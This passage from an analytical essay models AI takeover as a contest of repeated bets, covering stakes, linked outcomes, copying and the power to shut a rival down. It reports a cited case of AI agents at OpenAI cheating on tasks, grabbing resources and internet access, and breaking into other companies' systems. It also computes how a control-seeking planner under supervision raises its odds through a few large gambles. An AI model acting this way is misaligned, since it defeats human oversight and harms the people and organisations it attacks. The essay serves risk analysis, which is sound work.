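Larger stakes mean fewer rounds, about 11 on average instead of 770, so luck plays a bigger part. Linked outcomes have the same effect. If rounds come in groups of ten that all go the same way, because they depend on one election or one technology, the chance is again 21%. A strategy that is wrong from the start also links outcomes, because it loses in every market at once. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for decisions that are few, large and linked.

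Copying limits a party's advantage because an edge takes time to build up. With a 55% chance of winning each round, the party's holdings grow only from 10 units to about 20 on average over 100 rounds. Once the odds are even, its chance of winning everything equals its share of the resources. But how much copying helps depends on the number of rounds played before the rival catches up, not the number of months. A party fast enough to play a thousand rounds in that time would keep most of its advantage.

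The power to end the contest makes the largest difference. A party that holds 90% of the resources can shut down its opponent's accounts or computers instead of playing on one unit at a time and slowly losing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) provides a small example. It describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. Several groups formed in turn, and each was wiped out, but they broke into other companies' systems first, which suggests that people may notice late.

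A better planner would account for the risk of being shut down. With a 1 in 100 chance of being stopped each round, playing for one unit at a time almost always fails. If the planner stakes 10 units a round instead, and this doesn't make it easier to detect, its chance of winning everything rises from 0.1% to 16%. Close supervision therefore pushes a planner that wants control towards a few large gambles, where its skill matters least. This improves the defenders' odds, but it could lead to more attempts at something drastic.

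### When a ceiling on planning protects people

Whether a limit on planning would prevent a decisive advantage depends on several features of the contest.

| Feature | The limit prevents a decisive advantage if… | It doesn't if… |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | people with AI tools plan almost as well, so luck outweighs the difference | a small edge remains and has many chances to count |
| Speed and copies | both sides have them, or slow events set the pace | one side thinks far faster or runs far more copies |
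| Decisions | a few large, linked ones settle the result | many small, separate ones do |
| Copying | rivals adopt good methods within a few rounds | the lead lasts for hundreds of rounds |
| Inventions | both sides can make the same moves | one side finds a move that the other can't answer |
| Prizes | each side's share matches its performance | the winner takes everything, even if it wins narrowly |
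| Opposition | others can notice, unite and stop the leader | they notice too late or can't agree |

Only the first row concerns planning ability, and the factors in the other rows can outweigh it in either direction. People may be safe from a much better planner if they can reliably switch it off, but they could still lose to a rival that plans only as well as they do if it acts a thousand times as fast.
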